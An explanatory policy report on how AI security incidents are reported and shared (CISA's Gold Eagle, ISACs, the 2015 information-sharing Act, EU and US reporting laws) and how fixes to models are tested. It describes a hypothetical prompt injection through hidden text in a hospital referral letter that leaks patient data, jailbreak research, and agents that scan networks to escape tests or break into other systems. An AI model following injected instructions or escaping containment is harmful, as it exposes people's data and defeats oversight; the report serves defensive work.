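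If fifty companies use AI to examine the same open-source library and find the same flaw, then without coordination the library's volunteer maintainers have to work out that fifty reports describe one problem. Gold Eagle's software removes the duplicates and checks that the flaw is real. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, a report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure opens a case in VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon that CISA already used for disclosures. Engineers from government and industry then decide which flaws to fix first, a White House official told Gold (2026) for *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*.

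The White House declined to name the participating companies. Cairncross, then still in office, said only that they included developers of open-source AI models (Reuters, *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*). A company deciding whether to join therefore can't tell which competitors might see its reports.

According to the legal analysis on Mondaq, organisations should keep reporting active incidents through existing channels and use VINCE for traditional disclosures. Gold Eagle therefore isn't a place to report attacks on a model, such as a prompt injection campaign against hospitals. It can help protect the software around a model, and its remit would presumably cover a flaw that an AI model finds in the LangChain toolkit.

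### A White House task force without CISA

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", which is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and public interest groups. Clayton leads it with officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the announcement did not mention CISA.

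A month later CISA was still absent from public discussion of the task force. Experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. Their worry is plausible, because a power company needs an established contact it can reach even at night, and CISA has spent years building such relationships. Some critics think the agency was already too weak for the role. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, said in a comment on the June executive order that CISA was "in tatters" after losing a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

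The administration describes its approach as "whole-of-government" and has said that restructuring would return CISA to its core work, including protecting infrastructure. It has waived hiring limits for the agency, which has added more than 200 people in essential roles and expects to hire more than 400 others. Even if the figure given to Congress includes none of these roughly 600 people, adding them would leave CISA nearly 400 short of its size in January 2025. CISA would also still have no place on the task force.

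CISA's exclusion may be only partial. The agency helps run Gold Eagle, and its parent department is among those the task force will coordinate with, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The reported charter also covers whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards, a question that affects every channel described here. The task force has 120 days to report to Trump.

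At their meeting on 12 November, members also discussed how infrastructure operators could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA. None of this creates a reporting channel yet. If the task force recommends compulsory reports, someone will still have to receive them at any hour, analyse them and warn others. CISA is the civilian agency with the most experience of that work.

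### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain has no direct equivalent of the planned AI-ISAC. The National Cyber Security Centre takes incident reports and runs a free service called Early Warning. An organisation registers its internet addresses and domain names, and the centre notifies it when government or commercial data suggests an intruder on its network. These notifications could reveal a compromised AI server, but not a prompt injection that arrives through a normal customer conversation. The AI Security Institute, which tests models, knows more about model behaviour. The joint work on containing agents that Britain announced in October could connect the two bodies, if it results in a procedure for warning companies.

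European Union law requires some of the reports that American companies send voluntarily. Under the NIS2 directive, hospitals and other important organisations must give their national response team or authority an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The recipient should give initial feedback, where possible within 24 hours of the early warning. The national teams also exchange information through the EU's CSIRTs Network.

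The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. If an attacker manipulates a hospital's AI assistant, the hospital's report may therefore go to a response team in one country while the developer's goes to the AI Office in Brussels. The response team knows what happened to the patients and the AI Office can ask about the model, but someone has to notice that both reports concern the same attack.

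The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. It is unlikely to carry routine indicators of compromise, because American agencies accuse Chinese laboratories of extracting American models and neither government would want to reveal how it detects attacks. The channel could be valuable in the rarer case that an American company's escaped agent broke into a Chinese power company, because Washington could use it to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. The developer would have to tell Washington first, however, and in 2026 developers sometimes took weeks to discover what their agents had done.

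### One warning from a hospital

Suppose a hospital in Ohio has a chatbot that answers questions about appointments. A small software company supplies it, using a hosted model from a large developer. Someone uploads a referral letter containing hidden text, and the chatbot begins adding other patients' names and telephone numbers to its replies. A rule that detects telephone numbers in the output raises an alert at nine in the morning.

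The hospital's analyst removes the letter, cuts the chatbot off from patient records and writes a description of the behaviour. Several organisations could now use it:

| Who passes it to whom | What the recipient could do | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital to supplier | Restrict the chatbot's permissions at every hospital it serves | The supplier treats the leak as one customer's configuration error |
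| Supplier to model developer | Search for similar text and retrain a safeguard classifier | The developer accepts no such reports, or its privacy terms left it no logs |
| Hospital to Health-ISAC | Warn other hospitals the same day | The hospital's lawyers hold the report back |
| Health-ISAC to CISA | Forward it anonymously to banks and airlines | CISA has too few people to assess it |
| Developer to Frontier Model Forum | Warn competing developers | Their customers never hear of it |
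| Hospital or supplier to Carnegie Mellon | Find similar products and contact their makers | The makers have no complete fix to offer |

The warning is most likely to reach others within the health sector, where Health-ISAC already has members and a way to contact them. Legal fears could still delay it. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, has urged the government to address the legal risks that keep companies from discussing sensitive incidents, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. He was concerned about ANCHOR-CI, a new government forum that lacks the protections of its predecessor.

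Gold Eagle would be the wrong place to report this attack, because a person found it in progress and no AI model had discovered a software flaw. If SAFE has opened by then, it would suit the report well, particularly if the rule had caught the first reply before a patient saw it.

The warning is most likely to stall on its way to another industry. A bank whose assistant reads uploaded letters in the same way would hear of the attack through the ISACs and CISA only if the hospital recognised it and released the report, and Health-ISAC, CISA and the financial sector's ISAC each passed it on. If each of these five steps succeeded 80% of the time, only about a third of such warnings would reach the bank. A working AI-ISAC could replace both CISA and the financial sector's ISAC by sending Health-ISAC's report straight to the bank, which would leave four steps and raise the share to about 41%.

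## Why do organisations hold information back, and what changes that?

The hospital in Ohio has little to gain from sending its warning, even if its lawyers allow it. It has already dealt with the attack. It would have to write the report and answer questions, and it would risk embarrassment, while the bank and other hospitals would benefit.

### What silence is worth

Suppose ten firms run similar AI assistants, and each finds one attack a year that the others have not seen. Reporting an attack costs a firm 3 units of money and is worth 1 unit to each of the other nine. If all ten firms report, each gains 9 units from the others' reports, spends 3 on its own and ends up 6 ahead.

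Each firm still does better by keeping quiet. If *k* other firms report, a silent firm gets *k* and a reporting firm gets *k* − 3, so silence is worth 3 more whatever the others do. If every firm reasons this way, nobody reports and everyone gets nothing. The last column of the table shows what happens if only firms that report can read the others' reports:

| Other firms that report | This firm reports | This firm stays silent, reports open to all | This firm stays silent, reports for contributors only |
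|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 0 |

Real firms have some reasons to report first that the example leaves out. They deal with each other for years and can return favours. The reporting firm may also learn something from the recipients. Brown (2026), in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More*, argues that the real value comes when another team connects a finding to its own observations. A firm that expects a reply worth more than 3 will report even without a rule requiring it.

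### Members who must contribute

The Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit through which competing security companies exchange threat intelligence, works like the arrangement in the last column. According to the ISAO Standards Organization, every member must connect to the alliance's platform and meet a minimum sharing requirement. Brown's company, Trinity Cyber, contributes several thousand indicators a week. In return, it receives other members' indicators and, through a programme called Early Share, some of their research before publication.

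With the invented numbers, a firm benefits from contributing only once at least four other firms do, so a new group has to recruit several members at once. The alliance began in 2014 with four large security companies.

A minimum also encourages members to send filler. If every firm sent a report that cost 0.2 and was worth 0.1 to each of the others, each firm's net gain would be 0.7 instead of 6. The group therefore has to judge the quality of contributions as well as count them.

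A weekly quota is harder to apply to AI threats. A security company sees new malicious files every day, but an airline may discover only one prompt injection campaign a year and could never meet the quota. A sharing group for AI could accept other work instead, such as replaying an attack on the member's own assistant or measuring a shared detector's false alarms. It would also need an exception for emergencies, so that a hospital under attack would still receive warnings even if it had not contributed enough.

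### Five legal fears

Legal risk is part of the cost of 3. If the airline warns its competitors about the refund attack, a passenger whose conversation appears in the warning might sue, and a competition authority might ask why rival airlines are exchanging operational data. If the airline's lawyers commissioned the investigation, its findings are probably privileged, meaning that an opponent in court cannot demand them, but showing them to outsiders can end that protection. Once a government agency has the report, a journalist or a rival can request it under public-records law. A regulator might also use it as evidence for a fine.

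In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces all five risks. Its official text is in *Title 6—Domestic Security*, part of the US government's collection of laws on GovInfo. The Act has the same initials as the agency CISA, so it is called "the 2015 Act" here.

| Fear | What the 2015 Act does | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits over sharing | Courts must promptly dismiss them | Victims can still sue over the attack itself |
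| Antitrust | Companies may exchange threat information and help each other investigate | Exchanges for any other purpose |
| Loss of privilege | A report to the federal government waives no privilege or trade secret protection | The clause does not mention reports to other companies |
| Public-records requests | Federal and state agencies must withhold the information | Material outside the Act's definitions |
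| Use by regulators | Agencies may not use it to regulate or punish lawful activity | It may inform new cybersecurity rules, and prosecutors may use it for some crimes |

To be protected from lawsuits, a company that reports to the federal government also generally has to use the channel run by the Department of Homeland Security. If it emails an FBI agent instead, it loses that protection, even if the agent forwards the email to the department at once, according to the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024). The antitrust and public-records protections still apply to the email.

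Before sharing an indicator, the company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The hospital could share the hidden text from the referral letter but would normally delete the patient's name.

CNA notes that the 2015 Act also protects defensive monitoring, which might otherwise break wiretapping rules. The Act covers only monitoring for cybersecurity purposes, so a centre can probably rely on it when inspecting conversations for prompt injections, but has a weaker claim when inspecting them for questions about nerve agents.

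The Act doesn't require anyone to share information, and a company that receives a warning has no new duty to act on it. The Act reduces the burden of reporting but doesn't reward it. If legal protection cut that burden from 3 to 1, a firm in an open exchange would still do better to stay silent. In a group with a contribution rule, however, members would start to benefit once the group had three firms instead of five.

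Some of the fear of sharing may be exaggerated. *Sharing Is Caring*, a review of about a million feeds from an open sharing platform between 2014 and 2022, argues that simple cleaning of the shared data, or a different sharing architecture, would weaken the case for confidentiality. A group can also leave regulators out, as the financial institutions in CIISI-EU, a European sharing group, do. They exchange indicators through a central platform, according to the ECB's *CIISI-EU community rulebook*.

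### Does the Act cover attacks on AI?

The protections apply only to "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator is information necessary to describe or identify, for example, a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, or the harm an incident caused. A defensive measure detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability. The threat must be an action that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a computer system or its information.

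The government's guidance gives file fingerprints, network addresses and malware as examples of what companies can share, so a malicious model file easily qualifies. A scanning rule that finds the file would be a defensive measure, much like the guidance's example of a signature for an intrusion detection system.

A jailbreak is harder to classify. If it makes an assistant reveal other customers' bookings, it harms confidentiality and so fits the Act's definition of a threat. If it produces a bomb recipe, it may not fit, because the computer system is unharmed. The safeguard that failed may not count as a "security control" either, because the Act uses that term for controls that protect systems and information. The definition of a threat also excludes actions that only break consumer terms of service. So two developers who warn each other about a jailbreak for weapon recipes may have less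 legal protection than two banks that exchange malware fingerprints. This doesn't make the warning illegal, but the developers would have to rely on other laws.

The Act partly covers information about an agent's near miss. Suppose an agent in a closed test scans the network and finds a way out but fails to use it. The flaw it found is a security vulnerability, which a company can share even if nobody suffered harm. The scan resembles "malicious reconnaissance", although "malicious" fits poorly when there is no attacker behind the agent. Other developers would also want to know how the agent's training encouraged the behaviour, but background counts as an indicator only if it is necessary to describe the threat. A complete transcript probably contains much more than that. So would a copy of an entire hard drive, and the guidance says such a copy may fall outside the Act.

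Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, thinks one could argue that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he still calls for an update that includes distillation attacks. These attacks are borderline because the attackers often pay for access and break a provider's terms without damaging its systems. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would add a definition of AI and renew the Act through 2035. It is unclear whether that definition would cover jailbreaks.

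### A law that keeps expiring

The 2015 Act originally ran for ten years and lapsed after 30 September 2025, when the US government shut down. Congress revived it on 12 November 2025, but only through 30 January 2026 (Perkins Coie, *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015*, 2025). It lapsed again for a few days. On 3 February Trump signed an extension to 30 September 2026, retroactive to the first expiry (Wiley Rein, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). In September Congress extended the Act again, through 11 December.

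These renewals depend on bills that fund the government. At the end of November another such bill appeared inevitable, and the White House had suggested one that could run through 31 March, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. That bill would renew the 2015 Act only if Congress included the Act in it.

A longer renewal has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked it because he wants the law to bar the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His party is about to lose its majorities in Congress, so he may lose the power to block it in January, although the committee's new chair would still have to find time for the bill.

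The lapses seem to have done little immediate damage. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) describes the 2025 lapse's effect on sharing as apparently limited. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" either. His view carries some weight because he wants the law renewed and so has reason to stress the damage. But he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share.

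That matters more for AI than for ordinary security because many of the AI channels are new. An established group can continue through a lapse under its existing agreements, but a company considering joining SAFE or the planned AI-ISAC has to persuade its lawyers first. In a July letter quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), business associations similarly warned that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse depends on the Act's protections.

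### ANCHOR-CI

In mid-2026 the Department of Homeland Security set up ANCHOR-CI, a system of councils in which government and industry discuss threats to essential services. It replaced CIPAC, which the department had dismantled in 2025, and runs for an initial two years. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes four types of council: for single sectors, for problems that cross sectors, for regions, and for industries that fit no traditional sector. AI developers might belong in the last type.

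CIPAC protected its members from liability, so executives could discuss incidents in a group with less fear of antitrust or regulatory trouble. Health-ISAC points out that the document that established ANCHOR-CI doesn't include this protection. The 2015 Act can provide some of it while the Act remains in force. The Act probably covers a power company's description of a malicious file at a council meeting, but probably not its executives' frank remarks about which safeguards they can't afford, because such remarks are neither indicators nor defensive measures.

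### Compulsory reports

A law can also change the calculation by making silence expensive. Four recent laws require reports that may concern AI:

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Do other defenders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for serious disruption of essential services, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No regular route |
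| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties since 11 September 2026 | An actively exploited flaw in a digital product, or a severe incident affecting its security | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Other countries' response teams usually do, and the maker must inform affected users |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A critical safety incident, such as theft of weights that leads to death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Only an anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
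| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Probably only annual reports |

The Cyber Resilience Act helps other defenders the most, but it covers products such as software that customers install, and generally not models that customers reach only over the internet. The Act also defines an actively exploited flaw as one that a "malicious actor" has used without the system owner's permission, so a company could dispute whether an escaped agent counts as a malicious actor.

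California's reporting triggers would miss many of the incidents a security team cares about. The attack on Hugging Face, the year's most prominent AI security incident, apparently injured nobody, and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. One trigger covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the incident also shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably have concluded that California did not require a report.

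The European code fits that attack better because it specifically mentions cybersecurity breaches. It gives developers five days to report after they learn that their model was involved. OpenAI learned this on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 25 July. It had already told the public by then, so the deadline would have added little.

Deadlines of this kind can't speed up detection. Anthropic took about three months to find its April breach, and a deadline would have applied only from then. A deadline would have been more useful in the Medicare case, where the Australian government heard of the incident only the month after it was detected. The laws would also have to require notice to the victim, since a hospital can't know to change its passwords from a report sent only to authorities in Brussels or Sacramento.

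In the ten-firm example, a compulsory report that stays with a regulator leaves the firms worse off overall, because the one that files it still loses 3 and the other nine gain nothing. The regulator may learn enough to write better rules or investigate a careless company, which is useful but won't stop an attack next week.

Companies also have to believe they could be caught if they don't report. If the chance of discovery is *p* and the fine is *F*, reporting is the better choice when *pF* is more than the cost of a report. With a 10% chance and a cost of 3, the fine has to exceed 30. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so at 10% the expected fine is at most $100,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions. Such a company would probably worry more about damage to its reputation.

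### What conventional sharing has achieved

Organisations have much more experience with warnings about ordinary attacks, and the results are mixed. Automated Indicator Sharing, a free federal service under the 2015 Act, sends indicators directly between participants' computers. In September 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through it had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Much of the fall came after one federal agency stopped contributing because of security concerns. The inspector general also criticised CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors.

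The legal protections were in force throughout that period, so they weren't enough to keep organisations sharing information. But the figure doesn't show how much useful warning disappeared, because a million stale addresses add more to the total than one good description of a new attack.

Paying for threat intelligence doesn't guarantee good coverage. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, USENIX Security 2020) compared the indicators that two leading vendors sold. For 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, the feeds overlapped by an average of only 2.5 to 4.0%. When an indicator appeared in both feeds, one vendor listed it about a month before the other on average.

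If the vendors had found indicators independently, such a small overlap would suggest that each saw less than a tenth of what the attackers used. But they had different customers and methods, so their findings weren't independent and the true coverage may be higher. The result still supports pooling, because each vendor had many indicators that the other lacked, though it doesn't show how many of the indicators were worth having.

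Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals and found that customers worried less about coverage than about saving their analysts' time. A customer may prefer fifty well-explained indicators to a million it can't investigate.

Some of this carries over to AI. An exchange that depends on a few contributors is fragile, and a handful of developers serve most of the traffic to hosted models. If one of them left the Frontier Model Forum, the others could immediately lose a large share of their warnings. Analysts' time will probably be even scarcer, because they have to replay attacks on models repeatedly. A month's delay in sharing would make injected text less useful than it would a description of the tool calls that follow.

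The low overlap may not carry over to AI developers, because a developer that hosts its own model can see every request to it, whereas a security vendor sees only its customers' networks. Developers therefore have less to learn from others about ordinary attacks on their own service. They need to hear from each other mainly about campaigns that spread across several providers, and customers need to hear from developers about attacks the developers noticed first.

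### Voluntary or compulsory?

The best argument for voluntary reporting is that it produces faster and franker warnings. An analyst who trusts the recipients can describe an attack within an hour and include guesses. When the law requires a report, lawyers check every sentence and the company might report only what the law demands. Laws also define reportable incidents in advance, as California's does, while AI incidents keep taking forms that legislators didn't foresee. MeriTalk describes a letter in which 35 business associations argue that the speed of sharing depends on legal certainty.

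The best argument for compulsory disclosure is that the companies with the worst incidents have the most reason to keep quiet. A developer whose agent broke into someone else's database risks lawsuits, lost customers and a delayed product by disclosing it, and the owner may never notice the break-in. According to CNA, developers disclosed several such incidents weeks or months late in 2026, some only after independent researchers had found them. Voluntary schemes can't correct for this, because they receive only what their members choose to report.

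The argument for compulsory reporting is stronger for confirmed break-ins than for near misses, because a victim needs to know and the facts are clear enough to define in law. After a near miss, there is no victim to notify, the company can easily decide that nothing happened, and a threat of punishment would encourage it not to look.

American aviation separates mandatory reporting from voluntary reporting. Airlines and pilots have to report accidents to the authorities, but a pilot who made an unintended mistake can describe it to a confidential programme run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for pilots who report within ten days, and NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. An AI law could similarly require reports of break-ins and protect voluntary reports of near misses. It would also have to require whoever receives the reports to pass the technical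 details on to other defenders, which the AI laws of the EU, California and New York do not clearly do.

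## How do you test a fix to an AI model?

An airline that receives a warning about injected refund requests still has to change its own assistant. It can choose from six kinds of patch, listed here from the fastest to the slowest:

| Patch | Typical time | What it can fix | Side effects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut a permission or tool | Minutes | Damage done through that tool | Honest users lose the function too | Restore the permission |
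| Change the instructions | Minutes to hours | Simple, predictable misbehaviour | May alter answers on other subjects | Restore the old text |
| Update a safeguard classifier | 1 to 10 days | A known family of attacks | Blocks some harmless requests | Reload the old classifier |
| Update the software | Days to weeks | Flaws in code, such as unsafe file loading | May break links to other programs | Reinstall the old version, which brings back the flaw |
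| Fine-tune the weights | Weeks | A tendency of the model itself | May weaken other skills or refusals | Reload the stored weights |
| Replace the model | Weeks to months | Weaknesses that the new model lacks | Changes all behaviour at once | Return to the old model, if it is still available |

The time for classifiers comes from Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The company can often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but an attack that exposes a fundamental weakness may require new defences that take weeks to months. The other times are rough estimates and depend heavily on whether the replacement already exists. Installing a published software update may take minutes, and OpenAI took about a day to return ChatGPT to its previous model in April 2025.

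A stricter classifier catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. For Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic widened the "safety margin" of its cybersecurity classifiers, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. A company that asks for help scanning its own public servers may therefore get a refusal.

Some patches fall between changing the instructions and fine-tuning. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes one such patch, a prefix placed before the user's text like an instruction but made of numbers learned in training. It adds 0.003% to the model's parameters. In tests it reduced toxic, biased and harmful output, though somewhat less than a common light form of fine-tuning that needs about 200 times as many parameters. Deleting the prefix restores the original model. It is still unclear how well such a patch resists attackers who adapt to it.

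The airline can combine patches. Revoking the refund permission stops the losses within minutes and gives the team time to test a better classifier. Without that step, each day of testing would cost €240,000, at the €10,000 an hour in the earlier example.

### Why patches make attacks rarer

A repair to ordinary software can remove a vulnerability completely. Once a LangChain component can no longer run arbitrary code, for example, rewording the attack doesn't help. Developers can't fix a jailbreak or prompt injection by repairing one faulty line of code, because the model's response depends on billions of weights. Training the model to resist one wording makes similar wordings less likely to succeed, but some will probably still work.

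Attackers can also try again. If a patch cuts an injection's success rate from 35% to 1%, an attacker who plants 100 documents still has a 63% chance that at least one works. Even so, the patch helps, because three documents would have given the attacker at least those odds before, and a centre is far more likely to notice 100 malicious documents than three. Some jailbreaks have no quick fix, and Anthropic's draft severity scale lets staff rate them as more severe for that reason.

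Controls outside the model can be more reliable. If the booking system rejects every refund to an account that didn't pay for the ticket, the model may still follow the injected instruction, but the refund won't go through. This rule doesn't prevent other kinds of damage, though, such as an attacker telling the assistant to reveal bookings.

### The validation procedure

Suppose the airline trains a new classifier to catch the injected documents. The NSA and its partners recommend a full evaluation of accuracy, performance and security before an updated model returns to service, and CoSAI adds safety and compliance. For the refund attack, the procedure could look like this:

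| Step | What the team does | What blocks the release |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the attack | Replays the original documents on the old version and then on the new one | The attack fails on the old version, or still works on the new one |
| Test its relatives | Tries 3,000 paraphrases, translations and other formats | Any success |
| Test ordinary use | Runs 2,000 recorded requests, including genuine refunds | More than 10 wrongly blocked requests |
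| Test safety behaviour | Asks for other passengers' data and tries known jailbreaks | Any new failure |
| Compare the versions | Runs old and new on the same cases | More than 1% of cases newly wrong |
| Decide | Applies the limits in this column, written down before testing | Any limit exceeded |

The first step needs the same model version, instructions and documents as the real incident, with a dummy in place of the booking tool. If the attack fails on the old version too, the test environment probably differs from the real one, and a harmless result on the new version is weak evidence that the patch works. If the attack worked in 35% of replays before the patch, twenty failed attacks in a row afterwards are strong evidence that the patch had an effect.

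The related attacks show whether the patch blocks the method or just the original wording. An attacker might translate the hidden instruction into Polish, spread it over two paragraphs or put it in an invoice instead of a letter. The people who write the patch shouldn't see all of these test cases, because they might then write a patch that works only on those cases.

For ordinary use, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of tests covering important cases and past failures. Software reruns the tests whenever the model or the instructions change, or after a major update to the document collection. Two good answers may use different words, so the comparison checks for new factual errors, weaker refusals or leaked data instead of identical text.

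If other programs read the model's answers, the tests should also check the format of those answers. In a small manual trial of several Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one version wrote JavaScript when the task required Python, and another wrapped its output in an extra layer of data. In the same trial, a database function passed every test one day and failed one the next. *Test Before You Deploy* suggests that a silent change in the provider's infrastructure was the likely cause, but randomness in the model's output could also explain it.

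Setting the limits beforehand matters because a team that has worked on a patch for a week can easily find excuses for a bad result. The limits can be looser for patches that are easy to reverse. Revoking a permission during an attack needs a few minutes of testing at most, whereas new weights should pass the whole procedure.

### How many trials are enough?

If the patched assistant resists every attack in a test, its failure rate could still be above zero. When the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the team needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

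(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Claim about the failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |

If 20 replays all produce harmless responses, the team can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 14%. The procedure therefore uses 3,000 related attacks. If exactly one trial fails, the team needs about 4,700 trials in total to claim a rate below 0.1%.

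The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the team writes 30 paraphrases and runs each one 100 times. After 3,000 trials, the team knows a lot about those 30 wordings. But if none of them ever works, it can conclude only that fewer than about 10% of such wordings would. Repeating each wording is still useful, but new wordings add more information about the method.

### Attackers don't pick at random

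Even 3,000 independent trials measure only the average failure rate over the kinds of attack the team chose, whereas an attacker will search for one that works. Suppose there are a million ways to word an injection and 100 of them get past the new classifier. The failure rate is 0.01%, and 3,000 random trials have a 74% chance of finding none of the 100. An attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly.

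Attackers can also learn from each attempt. If one wording triggers a refusal and another gets a partial answer, the attacker continues with the second. Research since 2025, including *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), has found that defences which withstand a fixed set of attacks often fail against attackers who adapt to them.

Random trials are still useful for catching a patch that doesn't work. The centre also needs skilled testers who know about the patch and try to break it, to find out how well it resists a determined attacker. The centre can give them equal time on the old and new versions. If the old version fails after two hours and the new one after fifty, the patch has made the attack take much more work.

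Anthropic measured effort this way in a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 testers who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got past them on all eight. Each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. The classifiers Anthropic later deployed were smaller and had a lower target for false alarms, so they may have been easier to defeat.

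### Learning from a handful of attacks

A centre often has to write a patch after seeing only one or two examples of an attack. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this is enough, using one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote up to 1,000 variations per strategy, applying the same trick to other harmful requests. The researchers used these variations to build five kinds of defence for three language models.

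The best defence was a fine-tuned classifier that inspected the user's input. It reduced the success rate of new attacks with the same strategies by 99.6%. The researchers also prepared changed versions of each strategy, such as Morse code where the defence had seen a simpler cipher, and the classifier reduced the success rate of these attacks by 93.6%. Without the generated variations, attacks of both kinds succeeded about 12% of the time on average, compared with 1.3% when the classifier had all of them.

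Another defence used text patterns, which work like a search for particular phrases. It did well against the original strategies but much worse against the changed versions. Testing only the original strategies would have made the two defences look more alike than they were.

The classifier refused few additional harmless requests, but that result may be too favourable because Peng and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on harmless requests from the same public collection. They also chose the changed attacks in advance, so no attacker responded to the new defence. They warn that attackers who know the method may find ways around it. They also assume that somebody detects the first successful jailbreak soon after it happens. Even with quick detection, the patch would arrive too late if a single answer could cause great harm.

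Later work suggests that one update is rarely enough. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of labelled conversations and found that it got worse over the following nine months. Regular retraining helped the detector keep up with new attacks, and much of that retraining could use the detector's own labels, which are cheaper than human ones. This worked because the attacks changed slowly, so a sudden new method might still require human labels.

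*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a classifier that went through six rounds of such updates in production. Software monitors live traffic for new kinds of jailbreak and for harmful subjects that the classifier doesn't cover, then prepares the next version. The current classifier also helps filter the training examples for its successor. This saves work, but any consistent mistake the classifier makes could carry over to the next version, so a centre should keep some human-labelled test cases.

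### Better on average, worse for some

A patch can stop an attack and still break something that worked. Suppose the airline runs 2,000 ordinary cases on the old and new versions:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 1,560 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 340 |

The old version got 1,600 of the 2,000 cases right and the new one got 1,620, a gain of one percentage point. But the new version got 40 cases wrong that the old one had got right. These are called negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the negative flip rate as a share of all cases, which here is 2%. Some later studies divide by the cases the old version got right, which here gives 2.5%, so rates from different studies are not always comparable.

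Even the one-point gain is uncertain. If the update had made no overall difference, the 100 changed cases would still split 60 to 40 or more unevenly about 6% of the time. The 40 losses may also matter more than the 60 gains. If the new version describes baggage rules more clearly but mishandles requests for wheelchair assistance, the airline shouldn't release it.

Negative flips are common. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) found them in language models after even the slightest changes to training. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined five updates within families of openly published models. Every update raised average accuracy, by 4 to 20 points, but on a set of 164 programming tasks, each new version failed 10 to 17 that its predecessor had solved. Each old version had solved at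 most 125 of the tasks the study counted, so each update lost at least 8% of the earlier successes.

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) report that updates with smaller overall gains tend to produce more negative flips, where the new model gets wrong what the old one got right. Security patches could have the same problem, since they usually aim to leave ordinary performance unchanged, though many alter a model far less than these updates did. The researchers also trained an adapter, a small add-on to the new model, to preserve the old model's correct answers. In one update it removed about 40% of the negative flips.

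A model's answers vary from run to run, so some apparent flips between right and wrong are noise. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, therefore tested each model ten times on 2,000 exam questions. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, two small open models. Performance reliably improved on 15.3% of the questions and reliably declined on 12.7%. Qwen 3 did better in physics, economics and psychology but worse in law.

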